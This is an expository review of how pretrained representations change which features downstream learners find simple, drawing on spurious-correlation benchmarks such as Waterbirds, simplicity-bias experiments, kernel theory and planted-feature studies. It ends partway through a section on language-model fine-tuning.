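# How pretrained representations change which features are simple for downstream learners

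## What makes a feature simple for a learner

Pretraining means training a neural network on a large, general dataset before adapting it to a particular task. The network computes its output using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the weights in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the error on the training examples. Most image classifiers and almost all language models now start a new task from pretrained weights, mainly because they then need far fewer examples. There are usually several ways to get the training examples right, some of which fail when conditions change. Gradient descent tends to settle on whichever is easiest to reach from the starting weights, so pretraining can also change which one the network learns.

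A *core feature* is a property of the input that determines the correct label and keeps doing so when conditions change. A *spurious feature* predicts the label in the training data but not in general. In bird classification, for example, the bird's shape is a core feature and the scenery behind it is a spurious one. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko et al., 2022) uses a set of chest X-rays in which most of the images labelled with a collapsed lung also show a chest drain, which is part of the treatment. A classifier that detects drains would score well on this dataset but miss patients who have not yet been treated.

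### The Waterbirds dataset

The usual test bed for the problem is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made by cutting birds out of one set of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. The task is to tell waterbirds (gulls, pelicans, mallards) from landbirds. In the training set 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of an ocean or a lake and 95% of the landbirds in front of a forest, so the background is a spurious feature by construction. Each combination of bird and background forms a group. With the group sizes that Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, give, the training set looks like this:

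| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that used only the background would classify 4,555 of these 4,795 images (95%) correctly, but it would misclassify every image in the two small groups. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

*Ordinary training*, also called empirical risk minimisation or ERM, minimises the average loss (a numerical measure of error) over the training set. Sagawa and colleagues used ERM to train a ResNet-50, a common image network, starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Average test accuracy was 97.3%, but *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst, was 60.0%. The failure barely affects the average because each group is weighted by its share of the training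 set, and waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of that set. A network could misclassify two in five of them and lose less than half a percentage point of average accuracy. The failure didn't show up in training error either, because the network classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, presumably by memorising the exceptions.

Pretraining alone does not stop a network from relying on the background, but it helps a lot on Waterbirds. Using their own training settings, Kirichenko and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 reached a worst-group accuracy of 6.9% when trained from random weights and 74.9% when trained from ImageNet weights. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits with hair colour as the label and gender as the spurious feature, the gain was much smaller, from 39.8% to 46.9%. They attribute the difference to dataset size, since Waterbirds has too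 few images for a network to learn much about birds from scratch, while CelebA has 162,770.

### From pixels to a representation

A network's earlier layers turn the input into a list of numbers called the *representation*, which has 2,048 entries in a ResNet-50. For each class, the last layer multiplies every entry by a weight and adds up the results, and the network picks the class with the largest sum. A feature is *linearly decodable* if a weighted sum of the entries can recover it, even if no entry is dedicated to it. In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) tried to remove the spurious feature of Waterbirds from several pretrained representations. They found this hard even with full knowledge of the feature, because the representations entangle it with other information.

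There are two basic ways to adapt a pretrained network to a new task. *Linear probing* freezes the representation and trains only a new last layer on the task's data. *Fine-tuning* updates all or many of the weights, which changes the representation too. The Waterbirds figures for ImageNet weights above come from fine-tuning. The two methods may perform equally well on test data from the same source as the training data (*in-distribution* data) but quite differently on data from another source (*out-of-distribution* data). Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023), in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation Using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, adapted an ImageNet-pretrained network to Living17, an animal classification task whose out-of-distribution images show different subpopulations of the same classes. Both methods reached 95.2% accuracy in distribution, but out of distribution linear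 probing reached 81.2% and fine-tuning 71.7%. Living17 is a subset of ImageNet, so the frozen representation had an advantage that it would often lack on other tasks.

### A good feature that networks ignore

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of gradient-trained networks to rely on the easiest predictive feature and neglect harder ones. It is hard to study in ordinary photographs because "feature" has no general, rigorous definition, as *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by using constructed data whose features can be counted and ranked.

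The synthetic examples in Shah and colleagues' paper have 50 coordinates, any one of which is enough to predict an example's label perfectly. In one coordinate, a gap divides the two labels, so a classifier can separate them with one cut. In the other 49, the labels alternate in bands, or slabs, and a classifier needs four cuts to separate five slabs and six to separate seven. Shah and colleagues call a coordinate simpler when it needs fewer cuts (strictly, fewer linear pieces in the decision boundary).

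To find out which coordinates a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled a coordinate's values among the test examples, which breaks its link with the label and changes nothing else. Shuffling the one-cut coordinate reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the slab coordinates at once had essentially no effect on the networks' outputs, including their confidence. The networks were still capable of learning the slabs, since networks trained on the same number of examples without the one-cut coordinate reached 100% accuracy.

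A version with pictures gave the same result. Each image shows either a handwritten zero above a photograph of a car or a handwritten one above a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks, trained from scratch on 50,000 of these images, classified them perfectly by the digit, and swapping the vehicles did not change their outputs. Yet one of the four architectures, when trained on the vehicles alone, classified them with 95.4% accuracy.

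Networks still rely on the easy feature when it is the worse predictor. Shah and colleagues added noise to the one-cut coordinate so that it allowed at most 95% accuracy, while the seven-slab coordinates still allowed 100%. The networks reached only about 95%, and a search over 180 combinations of training settings did not change this. How well a feature predicts the label is therefore separate from how readily a learner picks it up. This readiness is called *availability*, meaning how strongly a representation exposes a feature to a learner, and so how little training the learner needs to use it.

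Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer. Their idealised data has *d* coordinates. One needs a single cut, one has three slabs, and the rest are noise. After a constant number of training steps, each of the *k* hidden units has a weight of about 2/√*k* on the one-cut coordinate. Its weight on the three-slab coordinate is smaller by a factor of roughly √*d*, and has hardly changed from its starting value, of order 1/(√(*dk*) log *d*). The test error is close to zero by then, so gradient descent has little error left to reduce by learning the slabs.

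### The same feature from another starting point

These networks started from random weights and received raw coordinates or pixels, but the number of cuts a feature needs depends on the learner's input. Let *x* be the three-slab coordinate from the proof. It equals 0 for one label and either −1 or 1 for the other, so no single cut separates the labels. Suppose that earlier training has produced a unit that computes |*x*|. That unit outputs 0 for one label and 1 for the other, so one cut at ½ separates them. The data haven't changed, but by Shah and colleagues' measure the hard feature is now as simple as its rival, because the pretrained unit already does part of the calculation.

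How simple a feature is depends on the learner. The shape of a bird is hard to compute from pixels, since the same bird can appear at any size, in any position and in many poses. But a network pretrained on photographs labelled by species has already had to compute something like it, and a last layer on top of that network may be able to recover the shape with a single weighted sum. Waterbirds is a favourable case for this. Izmailov and colleagues note that many of its bird types are among the classes in ImageNet-22k, a larger version of ImageNet. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) also treats complexity as relative to the model, and argues that differences in complexity between groups can do harm even when the data is balanced and contains no obvious shortcut.

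It is tempting to think of scenery as intrinsically easier than birds. Kirichenko and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the background became the label and the bird the spurious feature, and again fine-tuned a ResNet-50 from ImageNet weights. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4%, against 73.8% for the original task: now the bird led the network astray, to about the same degree. When they removed the two small groups from the training data altogether, the figures were 36.1% and 38.4%. Bird and background never disagree in that reduced data, so the two tasks have identical training sets, and the network showed no clear preference for the background. For a learner that starts from ImageNet, birds and scenery seem to be about equally available. (There is no matching run from random weights, so the comparison cannot tell how much of this is due to pretraining.)

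In an appendix, Shah and colleagues varied the starting point. They first trained a network on slab coordinates alone, then replaced a coordinate it did not use with a one-cut coordinate and trained further. The network kept using the slabs but came to use the one-cut coordinate as well. They also started from blends of the slab-trained weights and random ones. When the slab-trained weights made up less than half of the blend, the network ended up relying only on the one-cut coordinate, as it would from scratch. With larger shares, it still used the slabs, but much less than before. The head start therefore affected which features the network used but did not ensure that it kept relying on the slabs, even though the first round had trained it on the same slab features that later competed with the one-cut coordinate. Pretraining on a general collection of images does not guarantee that the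 network will have trained on the features that compete in a later task.

### Present, easy and used

Saying that a network has "learned" a feature can mean that the feature is present in the representation, that it is easy to extract, or that the trained model uses it. Izmailov and colleagues draw part of this distinction by tracing worst-group accuracy to how well the representation captures the core feature and how much weight the last layer gives it.

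One way to test whether a representation contains a feature is to freeze it and fit a new classifier on balanced data, where the spurious feature no longer helps. Kirichenko and colleagues did this with coloured handwritten digits sorted into five classes, where each class had its own colour throughout the training data. The trained network scored 0.0% on its worst group. A new last layer on the same representation scored 77.3%, against 94.5% for a network trained on digits whose colours carried no information, so the representation held much of the information about digit shape even though the original last layer didn't use it. In the digit-and-vehicle images, when digit and vehicle were perfectly correlated, a new classifier recovered the vehicle only about as well as it did from a control network trained on the digit halves alone, which gave 61.4%, where guessing gives 50%. When a second,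 harder digit replaced the vehicle, the same kind of control gave 92.5%. High decodability can therefore come from general-purpose detectors of strokes and edges, without the network having learned anything about the feature in question. A linear classifier can also miss a feature that is present in tangled form, as it would miss the three-slab coordinate above.

The direct way to test whether a model uses a feature is to change that feature, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the outputs change, as in the shuffling experiments. Worst-group accuracy is a rougher guide, because a low figure can mean either that the core feature is missing or that something else outweighs it. On Waterbirds, fitting a new last layer to balanced data raises worst-group accuracy to 92.9% for the network pretrained on ImageNet, but only to 53.9%, close to guessing, for the one trained from scratch. Kirichenko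 and colleagues also tested on birds against plain grey. A network with 73.8% worst-group accuracy on the normal test images reached 93.7% on the grey ones, so its existing last layer did give weight to the bird, and the background had been overriding it. They found that the network's score for a full image is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Deleting a feature is a less reliable test than shuffling it, because the model can treat a blank region as evidence. In the digit images, an empty top half resembles a one, which has fewer white pixels than a zero.

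Ease describes how many training steps or examples it takes before a feature affects the answers, and which feature does so first when several predict the label. Theory can quantify this for simple learners, but decoding scores and final accuracy do not measure it. Accuracy measured during training provides partial evidence. After one pass through Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues' network had an average accuracy of 93.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%; after 300 passes it had 97.3% and 60.0%. The network apparently learned to use the background first. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one in the training set, so a bias towards answering "landbird" may explain some of the early failures. It cannot explain all of them, because the network could not average 93.8% without recognising most of the waterbirds on water, and only the background distinguishes those from the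 waterbirds on land.

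## Theory: how a representation decides which feature is learned first

Even in a last layer with only two inputs, changing the representation can reverse the order in which a learner picks up a core and a spurious feature. Extending the analysis of this case to all of a network's weights gives the kernel theory used in much of the formal work on availability.

### Two features and one last layer

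Suppose a frozen representation has two entries, *a·c* and *b·s*. The core feature *c* and the spurious feature *s* are each +1 or −1, and the correct label is *c*. The positive numbers *a* and *b* set how strongly the representation expresses each feature. A last layer with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ computes the score *w*₁*ac* + *w*₂*bs*, and the sign of the score is the network's answer. Call *u* = *aw*₁ the core share of the output and *v* = *bw*₂ the spurious share. Training starts with both weights at zero and reduces the squared difference between the score and the label.

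Suppose *c* and *s* always agree in the training data. The gradient for each weight is the error multiplied by the entry it acts on, so every step changes *w*₁ in proportion to *a* and *w*₂ in proportion to *b*. The network multiplies each weight by its entry again when it computes the score, so the contributions of *c* and *s* to it, their shares of the score, grow in the ratio *a*² to *b*². These shares must add up to 1 to fit the labels.

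With *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, the core share ends at 0.1 and the spurious share at 0.9. An input with *c* = +1 and *s* = −1 then scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 and is misclassified. With *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, the same input scores +0.8 and is classified correctly. Only the representation differs between the two cases, since the labels, features and training method are the same. A feature can also gain strength by appearing in several entries. Nine entries with strength 1 count as much as one entry with strength 3, because each entry adds the square of its strength.

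### When the features sometimes disagree

Now let *c* and *s* agree in 95% of the training examples, as bird and background do in Waterbirds. Their correlation is 0.9. With very small steps, the shares change at the rates

d*u*/d*t* = *a*²[(1 − *u*) − 0.9*v*]

d*v*/d*t* = *b*²[0.9(1 − *u*) − *v*]

where *t* is the step size times the number of steps. At the start, when both shares are zero, the rates are *a*² and 0.9*b*². For *a* = 1 and *b* = 3 that means 1 for the core feature and 8.1 for the spurious one. Yet both rates are zero only at *u* = 1 and *v* = 0, so the final solution uses only *c*, whatever *a* and *b* are. Solving the equations gives these scores for inputs whose correct label is +1:

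| Training time *t* | *a* = 1, *b* = 3: features agree | *a* = 1, *b* = 3: features conflict | *a* = 3, *b* = 1: features agree | *a* = 3, *b* = 1: features conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.92 | −0.60 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

When the spurious feature is stronger, its share peaks at 0.77 at about *t* = 0.4, and conflicting inputs are misclassified until about *t* = 3.2. A model stopped at *t* = 0.5 would have 95% training accuracy but misclassify every conflicting input. When the core feature is stronger, conflicting inputs are classified correctly from the first step, and the length of training hardly matters.

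Regularisation can make the early preference permanent. A common form, the ridge penalty, adds *r*(*w*₁² + *w*₂²) to the average squared error and so favours small weights. A core share of *u* adds a penalty of *ru*²/*a*². With *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, this is nine times the penalty for an equal spurious share. With these values and any *r* above about 0.24, the solution that minimises the penalised error gets conflicting inputs wrong, however long training lasts. With *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, this doesn't happen for any value of *r*.

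Noise in the representation has the same effect as a ridge penalty, because independent noise of variance *r* in each entry raises the average squared error by exactly the ridge term. When *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, noise with a standard deviation of about 0.5 is enough to put conflicting inputs on the wrong side of the decision boundary on average, even though the core entry alone would still classify about 98% of inputs correctly, against 95% for the spurious one. The claim that the final solution uses only *c* therefore depends on the representation giving *c* without noise.

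Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, prove a general version for linear regression with many input dimensions. They define reliance on the spurious feature by replacing the core feature with an unrelated one and measuring how much the output still varies with the original label. With more examples than dimensions and no ridge penalty, expected reliance is zero. As the penalty grows, reliance rises, then eventually falls because a very strong penalty shrinks the whole output. If there is enough data and the core feature varies equally in all directions, the penalty that minimizes in-distribution test error lies in the range where reliance is positive and still rising. Tuning the penalty on in-distribution data therefore won't remove reliance on the spurious feature, because that feature helps predict the label as long as the correlation holds.

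They also show that a very wide network with a fixed random first layer behaves like linear regression with a positive ridge penalty, even without an explicit one. The size of this built-in penalty depends on how non-linear the network's units are. In their simulation, ordinary tanh units gave an effective penalty of about 0.05 and clear reliance on the spurious feature, while nearly linear units gave about 0.005 and almost no such reliance. Stopping training early acts much like a ridge penalty too, because both leave the slowly learned part of the solution unfinished.

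### From two features to a kernel

The *neural tangent kernel* extends this reasoning to a whole network. For a given input, the gradient of the output is a list of how much the output would change if each weight changed slightly. The kernel value *K*(*x*, *x*′) is the inner product of the gradients for two inputs, calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. It measures how far a training step on *x*′ moves the output at *x*. If two photographs share a background and the kernel value between them is large, learning the label of one moves the output for the other in the same direction.

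The kernel values for all pairs of training examples form a matrix. An eigenvector of this matrix is a pattern of scores across the training set that the matrix only rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue, λ. In an extremely wide network, the kernel hardly changes during training, so under squared loss the part of the error along an eigenvector shrinks as exp(−ηλ*t*), where η is the step size and *t* is the number of steps. The network therefore learns a pattern with ten times the eigenvalue in a tenth of the time.

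For the two-feature layer, the kernel is *a*²*cc*′ + *b*²*ss*′. With a correlation of 0.9, its two non-zero eigenvalues, divided by the number of examples, are 9.83 and 0.17. Swapping *a* and *b* leaves both values unchanged but changes which feature the faster-learned pattern resembles. With *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, that pattern is nearly the core feature and accounts for 99.8% of the label's squared length. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, it is nearly the spurious feature and accounts for 84%. The network needs the other 16% to get conflicting examples right, and the error in that part decays about 56 times more slowly.

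Pretraining matters in this theory because the gradients depend on the weights at which they are computed. For linear probing, the kernel is the inner product of two inputs' representations. It stays fixed during training, so the theory is exact for squared loss. Fine-tuning adds the gradients of all the earlier layers to the kernel, so treating it as fixed is only an approximation.

### Why shortcuts tend to have large eigenvalues

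Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, derive the eigenvalues for linear networks, which have no non-linear units, on clustered data. (An eigenfunction is an eigenvector for a continuous distribution of inputs.) For example, waterbirds on water could be one cluster and waterbirds on land another. When the cluster centres are at right angles, the eigenvalue for a cluster's direction is the average variance within clusters plus the product of the cluster's share of the data and the squared length of its centre. When most examples contain the shortcut, the big clusters therefore have the large eigenvalues, and the network learns their directions first. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) adds that noise can overwhelm core features not aligned with the leading directions of the kernel.

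The preference for large clusters can persist after training ends. Lim and colleagues show that the weight on a cluster's direction in the fully trained solution also rises with the cluster's share of the data, as long as examples vary within clusters. Without that variation, which has the same role as the noise in the two-feature example, cluster size would not affect the final weights. Earlier work attributed the preference to cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which drives a network to separate the classes by the widest possible margin. Lim and colleagues prove that a strong penalty on the size of the outputs, which stops this widening, leads to the same decision boundary as squared loss, and that this boundary still favours the large clusters.

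Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) prove in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* that linear networks have no bias towards available features, but that networks of ReLU units (which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero) do have one. This is consistent with the two-feature example because they measure bias differently. They rescale a feature and ask how the form of the learned function changes, ignoring its overall size. They also assume that the clusters are very tight, in which case a linear network has just one eigenfunction, and rescaling can only multiply the output by a constant. By this measure the network is equally insensitive to both features, even though its single eigenfunction already weights each feature by the square of its strength, exactly as in the example.

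For ReLU networks, Hermann and colleagues find that the bias depends on the product of a feature's strength and the distance it puts between the two classes. The bias can therefore favor a less predictive feature if that feature is sufficiently more available. The proof uses a quadratic approximation of the ReLU kernel, so it supports the direction of the effect better than its exact size.

### Measuring availability in a real network

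Lim and colleagues also define two measures for real data. They assign each training example a label *g* of +1 or −1 according to the feature in question. *Predictability* is the average of *g* times the true label. Their measure of availability is an average of the kernel's eigenvalues, weighted by how closely *g* follows each eigenvector and divided by the overall size of the kernel:

*A*(*K*, *g*) = *g*ᵀ*Kg* / (‖*g*‖² ‖*K*‖)

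In the two-feature example with *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, the availability is 0.998 for the spurious feature and 0.84 for the core one, and swapping *a* and *b* swaps the values. Two features that usually agree must have similar availability by this measure, even when one is nine times as strong in the kernel as the other.

To test the effect of pretraining, Lim and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to tell dogs from cats. In the training set, 95% of the cats and 5% of the dogs were dark, so colour was the spurious feature. They compared the true label with a shortcut label that counts only dark cats as cats. When the network started from random weights, the shortcut label was more available than the true label both early and late in training, and the network's test predictions followed the shortcut. When it started from ImageNet weights, the true label was more available throughout, and the predictions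 followed it more closely than they followed the shortcut.

This is the two-feature reversal in a real network, but it comes from one dataset and one architecture. The case was also favourable. ImageNet contains many photographs of dogs and cats, so pretraining had already taught the network the distinction the task required.

The same pretrained ResNet-18 showed no such reversal on Waterbirds or CelebA, where the shortcut label remained more available, but the differences were small. On Waterbirds, the gap was 0.018 under squared loss, with a spread of 0.008 over five runs. Under cross-entropy it was 0.015, with a reported spread of 0.045, which is too large to tell which label was more available. The Waterbirds shortcut label counts a bird as a waterbird only if it appears on water, so it differs from the true label only for the rare waterbirds on land, roughly six of the 500 images Lim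 and colleagues used to compute each value. A near tie would fit the role-swapping experiment of Kirichenko and colleagues, in which birds misled an ImageNet-pretrained network about as much as backgrounds did.

Lim and colleagues report a case in which their measure fails. They shrank the birds in Waterbirds by 40% and trained a ResNet-18 from random weights. Its final test predictions were closer to the background label than to the true label, yet the background label had lower availability throughout. The network had first learned to answer "landbird" for every image, because most training images show landbirds. The true label is closer to that constant answer than the background label is, so it appeared more available. When a task has several shortcuts, the measure can miss one that the network learns later.

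### Starting from scratch: the XOR model

In the two-feature example, both features are already in the representation. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse a network that has to build the core feature itself. Each input is a list of *d* values, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they match, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither value predicts the label on its own. The third value is the spurious feature, which equals the label except in a fraction *q* of examples. The remaining values are noise. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units. It starts from random weights and learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), using a fresh batch of examples at each step.

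In a very short initial phase, each unit's weight on the spurious value comes to match the sign of its output weight. The spurious weights then grow exponentially. The weights for the XOR rule could grow at a similar percentage rate, but the fixed contribution they receive at each step is smaller by a factor of about √*d*, so they start far behind. Before they can catch up, the network's predictions become confident on the examples where the shortcut works. Those examples then produce very small gradients, so the XOR weights almost stop growing.

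LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if conflicting examples are rare enough (*q* much smaller than 1/log *d*), accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the spurious feature predicts the right label and 0% on those where it predicts the wrong one. This happens within the number of steps that would be enough, up to slowly growing factors, to learn XOR without the spurious feature.

The outcome changes when conflicting examples are a fixed share of the data. In simulations with 100 dimensions and a large enough share, the spurious weights grew and then shrank, and several units began to learn the XOR rule around step 500. The network kept the spurious feature but used separate units for it. For an idealised single unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar calculate that the XOR weight grows at a rate of 2*q*(1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/*q*), which is about three times as fast with 5% conflicting examples as with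 1%.

A pretrained unit that computed the XOR of the first two values would help here as the |*x*| unit did with the slabs. Training a last layer on that unit and the third value would then reduce to the two-feature problem. If the two had the same strength, the core share would grow faster from the first step, and conflicting inputs would never fall on the wrong side of the decision boundary. This example is only illustrative, since LaBonte and Muthukumar did not study pretrained networks.

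### Other measures of simplicity

Without a kernel, one can still measure how easy a feature is by training a *probe* (a small classifier on a frozen representation) and looking at more than its final accuracy. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose measuring the *description length*, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations. In the online version of this method, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, sender and receiver train the same probe on everything sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next block. A label takes few bits if the probe gave it a high probability, so a feature that the probe learns from a few examples has a short description length.

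Researchers working on language often call this ease *extractability*. *MultiContrievers* (2024) defines it as the number of bits needed without the representation divided by the number needed with it. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) use extractability and the amount of evidence against the spurious feature in the fine-tuning data to predict which features a language model will rely on after fine-tuning. Extractability corresponds to the strengths in the two-feature example, and the amount of evidence corresponds to the correlation. Extractability varies greatly from feature to feature. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), the spurious feature's description length in GPT-2, a small language model, ranged across tasks from about a fifth to more than five times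 the target feature's.

Description length and kernel availability usually rank features in the same order, because a learner needs fewer examples and fewer steps to learn a feature that dominates the representation. They can differ on how much easier that feature is. In the two-feature example without noise, a probe trained to convergence could learn either feature from a handful of examples, so their description lengths would be almost the same, even though the ninefold difference in strength determines which feature gradient descent learns first. A short description length also doesn't mean that a model uses the feature. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) found that methods meant to stop language models from relying on biased features made those features easier to extract.

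The *intrinsic dimension* of fine-tuning measures simplicity by the number of directions in which the weights have to move. To estimate it, one restricts the weight changes to a random *k*-dimensional subspace and finds the smallest *k* that gives nearly the performance of full fine-tuning (90% is a common threshold). If the kernel stays fixed, a small random subspace preserves mainly the patterns with large eigenvalues, so a label that follows those patterns should have a low intrinsic dimension. But the measure applies to a whole task, so a low value may only mean that a shortcut solves the training set. To compare two features, one has to compute it for each feature on data where only that feature predicts the label.

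### What a fixed kernel leaves out

With a fixed kernel and squared loss, the error along each eigenvector shrinks at its own rate, independently of the others. In the XOR model, the features interact. The spurious feature becomes stronger as the network trains, and once the network predicts well with it, the gradients that would have taught the network the core feature disappear. A fixed kernel also cannot produce the later stage of the simulations, where units that initially encoded almost nothing of the XOR rule came to specialise in it.

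Fine-tuning raises the same difficulty. The kernel at the pretrained weights describes the first steps well, but *a* and *b* change as the earlier layers change. Fine-tuning might strengthen a core feature that pretraining left weak, or damage one that pretraining had made strong, and we cannot tell from the initial kernel which will happen. Theories of fine-tuning that allow the features to change, discussed below, focus mainly on the damage.

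## Experiments that plant two competing features

Shah and colleagues planted competing features in their slab data and digit-and-vehicle images. Later experiments of this kind vary how well each feature predicts the label (its *predictivity*) separately from its availability, and some also change what the network learned before the task began. Most date from 2020 to 2024 and use networks that are small by current standards.

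### Setting predictivity against availability

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained a small network on lists of 32 binary values. The first 16 values encoded an easy, linearly decodable feature, and the other 16 encoded a hard one based on exclusive or, the kind of rule LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, while the easy feature's match rate ranged from 50% (chance) to 100%. They measured how much the trained network relied on one feature by testing the network on examples in which the other feature carried no information about the label.

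When the easy feature was uninformative, the network used the hard one, so the 256 training examples were enough to learn the harder rule. But when the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time, the network already relied on it more than on the hard feature, even though the hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. The hard feature became difficult to decode from the last hidden layer whenever the network wasn't using it, while the easy feature stayed fairly decodable even when it was useless for the task.

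The easy feature had been more decodable before training, and the same pattern appeared in images. Hermann and Lampinen drew objects in ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. In the upper layers of untrained image networks, colour was the easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, the trained networks represented mainly colour. When shape and texture both did, the networks represented mainly shape. In some layers of one network, shape was less decodable after training alongside colour than it had been at random weights. If initial decodability is what matters, a pretrained network that makes shape easier to decode than colour should learn to use shape. Hermann and Lampinen didn't test this, and they warn that pretraining can also suppress features that a later task needs.

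*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, whose theory is described above, makes availability a number the researcher can set. Each example has a core value and a shortcut value. Hermann and colleagues multiply each value by a chosen strength, place each result along its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and add the two vectors to form the input. The strengths correspond to *a* and *b* in the two-feature layer. Some reliance on the shortcut is reasonable when both features carry information, so they subtract a statistically optimal classifier's reliance from the trained model's and call the excess *shortcut bias*.

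When both features were 90% predictive, the networks relied more on the stronger one. When the shortcut was 64 times as strong as the core feature, the bias towards it remained even with its predictivity lowered to 85%, and deeper networks were more biased. In an image version, the colour of a square carries the core feature, the colour of a circle carries the shortcut, and area replaces strength. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch favoured the circle when it had four times the area of the square, even when the circle was less predictive.

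A factor of 64 is large, and we can't infer from the synthetic data what the ratio is for birds and backgrounds. Hermann and colleagues therefore ran a version on Waterbirds, keeping the bird's predictivity at 99% and varying the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds in the wrong scenery fell much faster than it would for an optimal classifier. The networks relied more on the bird when it was enlarged, or when the background was partly blanked out, stripped of colour or made noisy. These edits don't isolate ease of extraction as well as a strength parameter does, because blanking or blurring a background removes information as well as making it harder to extract.

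They tested pretraining only once, by repeating these edits with a new last layer on a frozen, ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50. The network's reliance on the background shifted in the same way, and they concluded that pretraining helps. But they compared it with a ResNet-18 trained from scratch with all its weights free to change, so the architecture and the training method differed too.

Outside synthetic data, it is also harder to separate how available a shortcut is from how well it predicts the true label. When Lim and colleagues raised the correlation between a shortcut label and the true label, their kernel measure of the shortcut's availability also rose.

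### Learned equally well, represented unequally

Pretraining that teaches both features perfectly may not remove the problem. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a network with two outputs. One had to give the value of a single binary input, and the other had to indicate whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network reached perfect accuracy on new examples for both.

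They then calculated how much of the variation in the last hidden layer each feature accounted for. The easy feature accounted for far more. Its share kept growing long after the network had fully learned it, especially while the network was learning the hard feature. When they kept only the two directions in which the representation varied most, the network's accuracy stayed perfect on the easy feature but fell to chance on the hard one.

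In terms of the two-feature layer, *a* and *b* can differ even when the representation contains both features without error. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether this difference affects later learning by training new classifiers on these representations. The new label depended on the two features independently, and both predicted it equally well. The classifiers used the features equally when both were weak predictors, but relied increasingly on the easy feature as predictivity rose.

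The likely reason is how often the features agree. If each matches the label 60% of the time, independently of the other, they agree in only 52% of examples, and each supplies evidence that the other lacks. If each matches 95% of the time, they agree in about 90% of examples, so a classifier that has learned the easy feature has little to gain from the hard one. Spurious features in real training sets usually fall into the second case.

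Training order and feature frequency also affect how much of the representation's variation a feature accounts for. When Lampinen and colleagues taught the network the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still accounted for more of the variation. The gap closed only when they also counted variation due to any pattern in the hard feature's inputs, including intermediate steps in the calculation. Early training on a complex feature can therefore increase its share of the representation, but part of that share encodes the patterns used to compute the feature. Features present in 10% of examples accounted for less of the variation than equally difficult features present in half of them.

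Image networks without residual connections (links that carry a layer's input past the layer) represented colour most strongly, as expected, but ResNets, which have these links, represented shape most strongly when trained on the same images, although they too learned colour first. On another dataset, where each image had three objects and each question had only two possible answers, ResNets represented colour and texture more strongly than shape. A ranking of features found on one planted dataset may therefore not hold on another, even for the same architecture.

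### When a language model follows grammar

The networks in these experiments learned only a few features before the final test, whereas general pretraining covers far more. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured how the effect of general pretraining depends on the amount of text. They pretrained twelve versions of RoBERTa, a language model that learns by filling in missing words, each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion words. They also used the public RoBERTa-base, which they estimate was pretrained on about 30 billion words.

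Each of the 20 tasks pairs one of four grammatical features with one of five surface features. In one task, every positive training sentence has a main verb ending in "-ing" and contains the word "the", while the negative sentences have neither. Either feature alone therefore predicts the training labels perfectly. Each test sentence has only one of the two features, so the fine-tuned network's answers show which one it relies on. The test sentences also come from different templates than the training sentences, so the network can't succeed by memorising sentence patterns.

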